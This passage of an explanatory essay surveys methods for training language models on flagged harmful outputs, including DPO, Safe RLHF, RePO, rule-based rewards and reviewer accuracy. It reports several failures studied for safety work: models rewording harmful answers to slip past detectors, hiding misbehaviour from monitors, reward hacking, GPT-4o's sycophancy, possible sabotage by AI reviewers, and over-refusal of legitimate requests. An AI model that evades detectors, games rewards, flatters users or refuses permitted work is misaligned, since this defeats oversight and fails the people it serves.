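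In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principles, and its choices trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. The new assistant explained its objections to harmful requests, while the earlier ones had become evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to such requests.

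In Constitutional AI, the model critiques every answer to a set of prompts chosen in advance, so the method needs no detector. Targeted feedback would critique only the flagged answers, and an expert could write the critiques. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a more recent variant called self-distillation. After finishing a task, the model sees an automated checker's verdict and writes notes on how it could have served the user better. A copy of the model reads these notes and produces a new answer, and the original learns to give that answer without the notes.

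### Training on the pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the flagged answer as well as the correction. It comes from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to that problem, in which the best model gives each answer the probability

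π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *r* is the reward and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z* is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The standard model of preferences uses only that difference. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a separate reward model, and the loss for one pair is

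*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, the usual formula for turning a gap between two scores into a probability. The KL penalty is still implicit through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

The numbers below are invented for the pyrotechnics pair. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability of a whole answer, which is tiny because it is the product of hundreds of word probabilities.

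| | Before training (π₀) | After training (π) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | −120 | −110 | +10 |
| Flagged answer | −80 | −100 | −20 |

Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms in the loss are zero and *L* = −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.69. With β = 0.1, the gap after training is 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3, so σ(3) = 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. Each update makes the correction more likely and the flagged answer less likely, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ. This factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, so further updates from this pair will be small. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the 1 − σ weighting.

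The model is still far more likely to give the flagged answer than the correction. The flagged answer's log probability is 10 higher, which makes that exact text about 22,000 times as probable. The loss is low because it measures improvement over the reference model, under which the flagged answer's log probability was 40 higher. A correction in the reviewer's own prose makes the gap larger, because the model was very unlikely to write it. When the model that produced the answers in a preference dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers. For targeted feedback, that would mean training on the corrections first and then on the pairs of flagged answers and corrections.

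The loss also doesn't determine where the probability goes. Suppose the correction's log probability had *fallen* by 5 and the flagged answer's by 35. The gap would again be 3 and the loss the same, but the correction would now be about 150 times less likely. Probability would have moved to other answers, which might be safe, useless or harmful in a way that no reviewer has seen. A preference pair also doesn't record how bad the worse answer was or whether the better one was acceptable, so both answers in a valid pair can be harmful.

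### Subtracting a penalty

The reviewer's verdict can also join thousands of others to train a model that estimates how likely an answer is to break the rules, as Sparrow's rule model did. In reinforcement learning, the developer then maximises the average of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − λ*V*(*x*, *y*)

minus the usual KL penalty. *R* is a score for helpfulness, *V* is the estimated probability of a violation, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The scores below are again invented, and they leave out the KL penalty.

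| Answer | *R* | *V* | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 4 | 0.90 | 3.10 | −0.50 | −86 |
| Guarded answer | 3 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 2.75 | −2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full specifications, reworded | 4 | 0.02 | 3.98 | 3.90 | 2 |

Of the first three answers, the harmful one scores highest under a light penalty, the guarded one under a moderate penalty, and the refusal under a heavy penalty. The last row is the same harmful answer in words the classifier doesn't recognise, and it scores highest of all at all three penalty weights.

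The penalty lowers the probability of *y*⁻ but doesn't specify a replacement. Training raises the probability of whichever sampled answers score better than the model's average. Suppose the model gives the guarded answer once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples eight answers to each request. The guarded answer will appear among the eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the model is much more likely to settle on a refusal or a rewording. A correction gives the model an example of what to do, so it doesn't have to find one by sampling. That was one reason Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on revised answers before starting reinforcement learning.

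A correction also doesn't reward concealment the way a penalty does. Once the reviewer has written the correction, the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on any detector's score, so finding wording that the detector misses doesn't lower the loss. A model trained with a penalty can avoid it by finding such wording, but experiments with real detectors are needed to show whether models do this in practice.

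### Limiting the average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) developed a way to avoid setting λ by hand. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, and a worker can record both without weighing one against the other. Workers agreed on 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67% for harm, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. Ji and colleagues also collected separate judgements.

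Dai and colleagues trained a reward model *R* on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model *C* on the harm judgements. A limit on harm needs a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone can't supply, so they also trained the cost model on labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. With these labels, a positive cost means the answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe.

Ideally, they wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping *C*(*x*, *y*) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. That is very difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

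maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] subject to E[*C*(*x*, *y*)] + *d* ≤ 0

E stands for the average over requests and answers, and *d* is a constant that tightens or loosens the limit. To solve the problem, they turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[*R*] + λ(E[*C*] + *d*)

The training algorithm alternates between updating the model and updating the weight λ. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is well below it. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the best fixed weights did worse than the adjustable one.

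"Safe RLHF" reports three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, new prompts were collected from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the paper's test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, as judged by crowdworkers. That is a large improvement, but the starting model gave harmful answers to about half the prompts. A modern model in ordinary use may give a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand or fewer, and an average is a poor measure of safety when harm is that rare.

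#### How an average can hide the worst cases

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "safety compensation". Suppose a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its answers are harmful. This happens more easily when harm is rarer. If 999 answers each have a cost of −5 and one terrible answer has a cost of 100, the average is about −4.9. The adjustable weight would shrink towards zero, and training would focus on helpfulness almost as if the terrible answer did not exist.

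Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), stops safe answers from earning credit. It replaces each cost with max(*C*, 0), so the costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, and the average is 2.5, which is above the limit. The objective becomes

E[*R*(*x*, *y*) − λ max(*C*(*x*, *y*), 0)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

In practice, RePO divides each batch of new answers into safe and unsafe ones according to the cost model. It uses the safe answers to train the language model for helpfulness alone, and the unsafe ones to train it for both helpfulness and lower cost. This is close to targeted feedback, with the cost model as both detector and reviewer. The penalty weight λ never falls, even after a long run of safe answers. Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal version is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, but the practical version caps λ and works from samples, so it has no such guarantee.

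They first tried both methods on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The next table shows results for two models that started above the limit.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
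|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuned only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The fifth row shows compensation clearly. The average cost is well below zero, yet the cost model rates nearly a quarter of the answers as unsafe. RePO did better on every measure and, according to the reward model, made neither model less helpful than before. However, the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the scores in the fourth column, so those scores probably overstate how safe both methods made the models. GPT-4's scores are much lower, perhaps partly because it judged a different mix of prompts, but it still rated more than a quarter of the best model's answers as unsafe.

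*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends averages by arguing that enforcing safety answer by answer makes training brittle, because the worst violation dominates. Its own method penalises the model only when the average cost exceeds the limit, which amounts to taking max(E[*C*], 0) instead of E[max(*C*, 0)]. In the two-answer example, that penalty is zero. The objection applies most to a rule under which the single worst answer determines the update, and less to RePO, which averages the violations. But a noisy cost model would still push a model trained with RePO towards over-refusal, because random errors that make a safe answer look harmful add to the penalty, while errors that make it look safer can't subtract from it.

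*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) observes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability. A model trained this way could presumably still meet the limit by offsetting a few harmful answers with very safe ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a later method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. In principle, that should make such offsetting harder.

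### Turning the flag into a principle

The methods so far train the model on the flagged answer, its correction or a score. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using the flag to write new training material. (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) A language model writes several descriptions of what went wrong, from narrow to broad. For the pyrotechnics answer, a narrow description might be that it listed components for igniting charges from a distance. A broader one might be that it gave specifications as useful to an attacker as to a professional, when nothing showed which the user was. The developer turns the descriptions into one or more principles and trains on those, using Constitutional AI or a related method called deliberative alignment. In deliberative alignment, a copy of the model reads the relevant safety rules, reasons about them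 and answers. The original model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the rules.

The supervised part of this has the same objective as fine-tuning on a correction, but it uses many requests and trains on answers that a model wrote with a principle in its prompt. It raises the probability of answers that follow the principle, including on subjects far from fireworks, and lowers the probability of the flagged answer only indirectly. The developer has to decide how general the principle should be, and one example gives little guidance. A principle that is too narrow doesn't fix similar failures, while one that is too broad could stop the model from answering ordinary chemistry questions.

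The essay argues that this is less likely than penalising the output to teach the model to hide misbehaviour. Penalising every answer that a detector catches favours both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the detector misses. A principle can cover the whole class of misbehaviour, including versions that are harder to detect, and the model learns from examples of good behaviour instead of from the absence of a flag.

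The argument is plausible for the supervised stage, for the same reason that a correction doesn't reward concealment. It is weaker for the reinforcement learning stage that usually follows, where a judge scores the model's answers and the model can learn to exploit the judge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom the essay quotes, raises a deeper objection to this sort of training. He argues that it works because a promise to be honest usually comes before honest text in human writing, and the model has absorbed that pattern. As later training moves the model further from its original state, there is less reason to expect the pattern to hold.

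The essay offers the proposal as a best guess and reports no experiment testing it. Constitutional AI shows that training a model on principles can make it less harmful, but Bai and colleagues chose the principles in advance and didn't compare the method with penalties from a detector. Researchers could test the proposal directly by training two copies of a model on the same flags, one with a penalty and the other with extracted principles, and then using a held-out detector to look for hidden misbehaviour.

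### Changing the conditions of training

The essay also lists responses to a flag that change the process that produced the answer. The list was originally for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, and some items fit that problem best. If a model passes a coding test by exploiting a mistake in the test, the developer can fix the test. Similarly, for the pyrotechnics answer, the developer could check whether the reward model rewards technical detail regardless of the subject, and correct that if so.

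Another option is inoculation prompting, in which the developer explicitly asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompt. If the prompt tells the model to give full specifications whatever the risk, training may tie the harmful answer to that instruction, making the model less likely to repeat it without the instruction. Persona steering aims for a similar effect by adjusting the model's activations during training. Inoculation doesn't need a verdict on each answer, so it could also help with failures the detector missed. However, the essay's author is uneasy about inviting misbehaviour, and also notes that when the model behaves well despite such a prompt, training rewards it for disobeying an instruction.

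## Who should judge flagged outputs, and how accurate must they be?

In the earlier example, about 8 of 1,000 flagged outputs are harmful. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 and is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs. On average, the reviewer labels 7.6 of the 8 harmful outputs as harmful, but also 49.6 of the 992 harmless ones. About 50 of the roughly 57 outputs labeled harmful are therefore harmless, so a developer who trained on these labels would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless outputs.

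| Accuracy on harmful outputs | Accuracy on harmless outputs | Correct harmful verdicts | Wrong harmful verdicts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 7.6 | 49.6 | 87% |
| 100% | 95% | 8.0 | 49.6 | 86% |
| 95% | 99% | 7.6 | 9.9 | 57% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 7.6 | 1.0 | 12% |

Clearing harmless outputs more accurately cuts the wrong verdicts from 50 to 1, while recognising harm more accurately hardly helps, because so few of the outputs are harmful. Overall accuracy hides this difference, since a reviewer who cleared all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right 99.2% of the time. A developer should therefore measure the error rates on harmful and harmless outputs separately, for example by mixing outputs with known verdicts into the queue.

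The detector doesn't cause the shortage of harmful outputs, since a random sample would contain even fewer. But the harmless outputs it flags are those that most resemble harmful ones, so reviewers probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary text. The developer also plans to train specifically on these few verdicts, so mistakes would make up a larger share of the training data than if thousands of easier verdicts were included.

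A second review can remove most of the wrong flags with little extra work. If another reviewer, also 95% accurate, reads only the 57 flagged outputs, and the developer keeps the flags on which both agree, about 7.2 correct and 2.5 wrong ones remain. A third reviewer, reading only those, would leave 6.9 correct and 0.1 wrong. The two extra reviews take fewer than 70 judgements in total, but they work only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, because people who misread the policy in the same way will flag the same harmless outputs.

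### How often reviewers agree

Even verifying that a reviewer is 99.9% accurate on harmless outputs is hard. By the formula used earlier for audits, the reviewer would have to clear about 3,000 known harmless outputs without a mistake. Someone would also have to know the correct verdicts, so researchers usually measure how often reviewers agree instead.

Experts often disagree. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations were desirable. If every reply had one right verdict and the clinicians erred independently, each would be right only about 82% to 87% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in professional opinion, and in those cases there is no single right verdict. The crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed slightly less often, but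 they were comparing two answers rather than judging one.

Raw agreement can also mislead when one verdict dominates, because two reviewers who clear nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

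In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude and GPT-4o agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses, but their kappa was only 0.67. They disagreed on 12 responses, and each had labeled only about 20 unsafe. Targeted feedback would train on those unsafe verdicts, and the figures imply that when one model labeled a response unsafe, the other agreed about 70% of the time.

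Several recent studies have compared language models' judgments with people's. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tested the majority vote of five models on responses from audio-visual systems. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used a majority vote on responses in several languages, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) looked at models' reasoning as well as their final answers. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with two experts on simulated counselling conversations.

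| Study | Responses checked | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 | not given | 0.86 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500 | 92% | 0.82 |
| *Chain of Risk*, final answers | part of a sample of 80 | 87% | 0.74 |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | 200 per language | about 94% | not given |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |

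In *Chain of Risk*, the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, and in *Omni-SafetyBench* they came close to the human reviewers' own kappa of 0.84. So on clear policies, a good language model seems about as consistent as a trained person. But most of these samples contained a far higher share of harmful responses than a pool of flags would. If a model wrongly judged 6% of harmless outputs harmful, it would produce about 60 false alarms per 1,000 flags.

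The counselling result is more worrying than its raw agreement suggests. The model caught more than 91% of the replies that the experts called harmful, but the published figures imply that it also found harm in over half of the replies they cleared. The researchers designed the conversations to cover seven kinds of harm, so even the cleared replies were probably borderline, as many flagged outputs are.

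The reliability of a model's safety judgments depends on the subject as much as on the model. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge responses to about 350 requests, first in the original language and then in translation into five others. On violence and similar subjects, most of the models gave fairly stable safety verdicts. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Cohere's Command-A gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where zero is the level expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, gave every one the same safety verdict in every language.

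Those six models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may be more consistent. However, Haiku's verdicts reflect a different policy more than a failure to understand the text, and a more capable model could apply the wrong policy with perfect consistency. Consistent errors are particularly harmful in training because fifty wrong verdicts against financial advice would train a model to refuse it, whereas the same number scattered over unrelated subjects would mostly add noise.

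### Users are better at flagging than at judging

Users know whether an answer pleased them, but an answer can please them without being good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces its model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' tendency to favour agreeable answers probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated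 the effect of the ratings.

Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that governed releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. The few experts had noticed something that the far more numerous ratings did not measure.

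*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, argued afterwards that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. A thumbs-up on a harmful answer may only mean the user got what they wanted. Thumbs-down ratings are easier to defend because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean something went wrong, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to investigate them.

### Judging by written rules

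Careful annotators can also teach a model the wrong behaviour if their instructions leave gaps. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who favoured replies that gave suicidal users an American hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Correcting this can mean collecting the labels again. The paper's alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, has a language model apply detailed written rules. Constitutional AI also uses written principles, but they are much more general and leave the model to decide what counts as harmful.

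The method works as follows:

1. The developer writes a policy that sorts requests into types and specifies the right response to each. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief refusal, a message from a suicidal user for an empathetic one, and a request to classify hateful text for compliance.
2. The developer breaks each kind of response down into simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user".
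3. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given response. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions.
4. Rules rank the possible combinations. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, which ranks above an answer with the forbidden content.
5. A small linear model learns how much weight to give each probability, so that the total reward reproduces this ranking.
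6. Reinforcement learning then uses that total directly as its reward.

The total reward is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*ₕ(*x*, *y*) + Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*, *y*)

where *R*ₕ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ are the grader's probabilities (and some combinations of them), and *w*ᵢ are the weights. For each pair of responses in which one should rank higher, the fitting procedure minimises max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better)). Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1. The loss is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If the weights add 2 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the instructions, the scores become 3 and 2, and the loss falls to zero. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

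Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards was slightly less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal. The test included only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal, so the difference in safety comes from a handful of answers. On a larger set of unsafe requests from real users, an automated measure found no forbidden content in 69%, 99.8% and 96% of the three models' answers, respectively.

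The human labels did badly partly because of how OpenAI had collected them. In the first attempt, the model refused every acceptable request in the test. Only a third of the examples built on acceptable requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety labels made up 1% of its training data. Mu and colleagues added more bad refusals before running the comparison in the table, but the first attempt shows that a dataset can be unbalanced even when its labels are accurate.

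The quality of the grader was also crucial. The smallest grader judged 44% of the individual statements correctly and the largest judged 94%, and models trained with larger graders refused fewer acceptable requests. An accuracy of 94% would be far too low for the 1,000 flags at the start of this section, but it was good enough here because Mu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of requests the model should firmly refuse and requests it should answer.

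Newer work supports asking narrow questions. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, verdicts on regulated advice were most stable when the question concerned something visible in the text, such as whether the response explained its decision or gave a warning. They were much less stable when the question was whether the response was "safe".

OpenAI has since moved away from fixing the type of response in advance. It trained GPT-5 with a method that *Helping people when they need it most* calls safe completions, which allows guarded answers such as the model's reply to the pyrotechnics question. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, but the models differ in many other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the improvement.

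### Does seeing the flag bias the reviewer?

A reviewer who knows a detector flagged an output may look harder for something wrong with it. The best evidence on this comes from other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias in aviation and monitoring, where people overlook problems that a system fails to flag and follow its advice even when that advice is wrong.

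In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them accept more wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

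Targeted feedback could make reviewers too lenient rather than too suspicious, because clearing a doubtful output spares them from writing a safe answer to replace it. Asking one person for the verdict and another for the correction would remove that incentive. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement can overstate quality when reviewers have all seen the same suggestion. If every reviewer can see the detector's verdict, their second opinions are not independent, and the calculated drop from 50 wrong verdicts to 2.5 no longer holds.

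The same difficulty affects AI critics, which point out possible faults to a human reviewer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a reviewer may defer to a persuasive explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

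Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help from an AI fact-checker make people better at judging whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. When the fact-checker was right, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy from 71% to 86%, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did unaided. Showing only search results and quotations from sources raised accuracy to 79% when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference in either case.

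This suggests showing reviewers the relevant passage and the rule it may break, but hiding the detector's score. The advice may not suit every reviewer, though. After more practice, participants no longer benefited from the evidence, and seeing the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. Harms also differ from facts, which a reviewer can look up.

### Dividing the work between people and models

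Jain and colleagues also tested splitting the judging between a model and people. They ran the model fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People judged the sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. The model alone was 87.7% accurate and people alone were 80.6% accurate by majority vote, while the combination reached 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when people were given the search results and quotations.

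The gain came from 280 difficult sentences, on which people were right 71% of the time and the model only 60%. But the model had made about 236 mistakes in total, and more than half were in sentences it was confident about, so nobody checked them. When people review only the doubtful cases, confident errors go uncorrected. Reviewing only flagged outputs has a similar limit, since it doesn't catch harmful outputs the detector failed to flag.

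*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label a whole set of preference pairs, then trained a reward model on those labels. A label was probably right if the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o preferred much higher than the other, and suspect if the gap was small or negative. The method reversed the most suspect labels automatically and sent the next most suspect group to people. It then trained a new reward model, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

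GPT-4o's initial labels were 74.7% accurate on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose own labels are imperfect. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, a gain about 16 times as large as that from labeling the same number of random pairs. A language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better than one trained entirely on human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy labels. Repeating the process without new human labels brought almost no improvement.

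The method depends on GPT-4o's mistakes being inconsistent with its other labels. If GPT-4o always misjudged one kind of harm, the reward model would learn that mistake and give those pairs high-confidence scores. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the most confident labels, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data, so it would reveal only a large mismatch between the labels and human judgment.

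The work of judging flagged outputs could be divided more simply. A language model could judge all 1,000, and experts could check every harmful verdict, whatever the model's confidence. At the accuracy assumed at the start, experts would make 57 judgements instead of 1,000. Unaided participants in Jain and colleagues' first experiment made about 25 judgements an hour. At that speed, the experts' work would take a little over two hours instead of 40. Experts would also need to read some of the outputs the model cleared, since some may be harmful.

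### What people still add

Human reviewers add the most when they know something the model doesn't, or when the developer hasn't yet decided what the policy should be. A clinician may recognise a reply that would feed a delusion, and a test user may notice a change in tone that no evaluation measures. Jain and colleagues add that people are by definition the authority on their own preferences, and that a capable AI reviewer might deliberately sabotage the judging. A human reviewer can also catch errors that the AI reviewer shares with the model in training, which matters most when both models come from the same developer.

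This doesn't require a person to read every flag, and there is only weak evidence that people judge individual outputs more accurately than current models. The routing experiments used factual claims and general preferences, while the safety studies mostly used small samples with a high proportion of harmful outputs. A more useful test would give the same 1,000 flagged outputs from ordinary use to crowdworkers, experts and language models, hide the detector's result from half of each group, and count how many harmless outputs each group labeled harmful.

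## Has training on a model's own failures made it safer?

The most direct test would train two copies of one model with the same reviewing budget, one on judgements of flagged outputs and the other on judgements of randomly chosen outputs. New testers would then try to make each copy misbehave. Existing studies tend to leave out part of this comparison. Several found that a model became safer after training on the kind of failure it was known to make, but few checked whether the same effort spent on other data would have worked as well.

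### Failures that people provoked

Sparrow, DeepMind's rule-following chatbot, is probably the closest match to targeted feedback. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked each participant to try to make Sparrow break a single rule, such as a ban on financial advice. They trained a classifier on the participants' judgements of whether Sparrow had broken the rule, then used it as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, along with human raters' preferences. Participants repeated the exercise on each improved version, so the training data reflected the model's current failures.

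Sparrow, the trained chatbot, broke the targeted rule in 8% of attacks, about a third of the original model's rate, but the two models differed in several other ways. The original was Chinchilla, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, with a prompt that demonstrated good behaviour. Sparrow had also had supervised fine-tuning on good conversations, and it could search the web and quote what it found. Before each reply, it wrote eight candidates and sent the one that the reward models scored highest. This selection step uses the rule classifier as a filter and does not change the weights, so part of the improvement came from selecting outputs rather than from training.

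A smaller comparison by Glaese and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of training. They trained several versions of Chinchilla without web search or the choice between candidate responses. Rewarding only what raters preferred made the model more popular, but it broke rules more often. Adding the rule classifier to the reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial prompts to the training conversations. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and people still preferred it to the original. This is good evidence that training on judgements of a model's failures can make the model itself safer.

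There is less evidence that the improvement extends to new kinds of harm, because the final test used the same rules and the same style of attack as the training. Even on those rules, Sparrow did no better than the original model on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these rules to protect the annotators' well-being, which fits the idea that the labels produced the improvement on the other rules. Glaese and colleagues suggest two other causes. Web searches often turned up pages that supported a rule-breaking answer, and many of the raters who compared replies for quality had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without realising it.

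A detector that checks one output at a time also can't find harms that appear only across many conversations. A chatbot that rarely mentions women when asked about notable scientists may never give an answer that a reviewer would condemn. Reinforcement learning doubled the average score for this kind of bias, from 0.05 to 0.10, on ambiguous questions about people from different social groups. A score of 0 is an even balance, and 1 means always favouring the stereotype.

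### A better filter or a better model?

An earlier study had people provoke failures in the same way but used the labels mainly to improve a detector. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, asked crowdworkers to talk naturally to a chatbot while goading it into offensive replies. They collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages, and three other people checked the labels. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those, or roughly 10,500.

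The test used 180 adversarial conversations, drawn from attacks on many chatbots so that no single model's weaknesses dominated. BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, replied safely 55% of the time. When a classifier trained on the new conversations replaced dangerous exchanges with a change of subject, the figure rose to 94.4%. But BlenderBot itself had not changed, so this result shows that the labels are useful for blocking dangerous exchanges.

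Xu and colleagues also retrained the chatbot on conversations between people. They used a classifier to flag offensive examples and replaced the reply in each with an offer to change the subject. The retrained model gave safe replies 78.3% of the time without a filter, and people found it about as engaging as the original. It did even better on a second test made from abusive Wikipedia comments, so the improvement held for more than one kind of input.

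The retraining did not test learning from the model's own failures, though. The offensive examples came from people, and the classifier that chose them had apparently not been trained on the new adversarial conversations. Used as a filter, it achieved 83.9%, compared with 94.4% for the classifier that had been trained on them. The study therefore shows that labelled chatbot failures improve a detector and that corrected examples improve a chatbot, but it does not combine the two.

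In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues compared discarding flagged data with correcting it by training smaller chatbots on the same data with the flagged examples either removed or corrected. On Reddit conversations, a safety classifier rated 6.8% of replies as unsafe when the examples had been removed and 0.2% when they had been corrected. This supports teaching the model a replacement for the bad behaviour, although a classifier can easily rate a stock change of subject as safe.

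### Automated fixes for ten known failures

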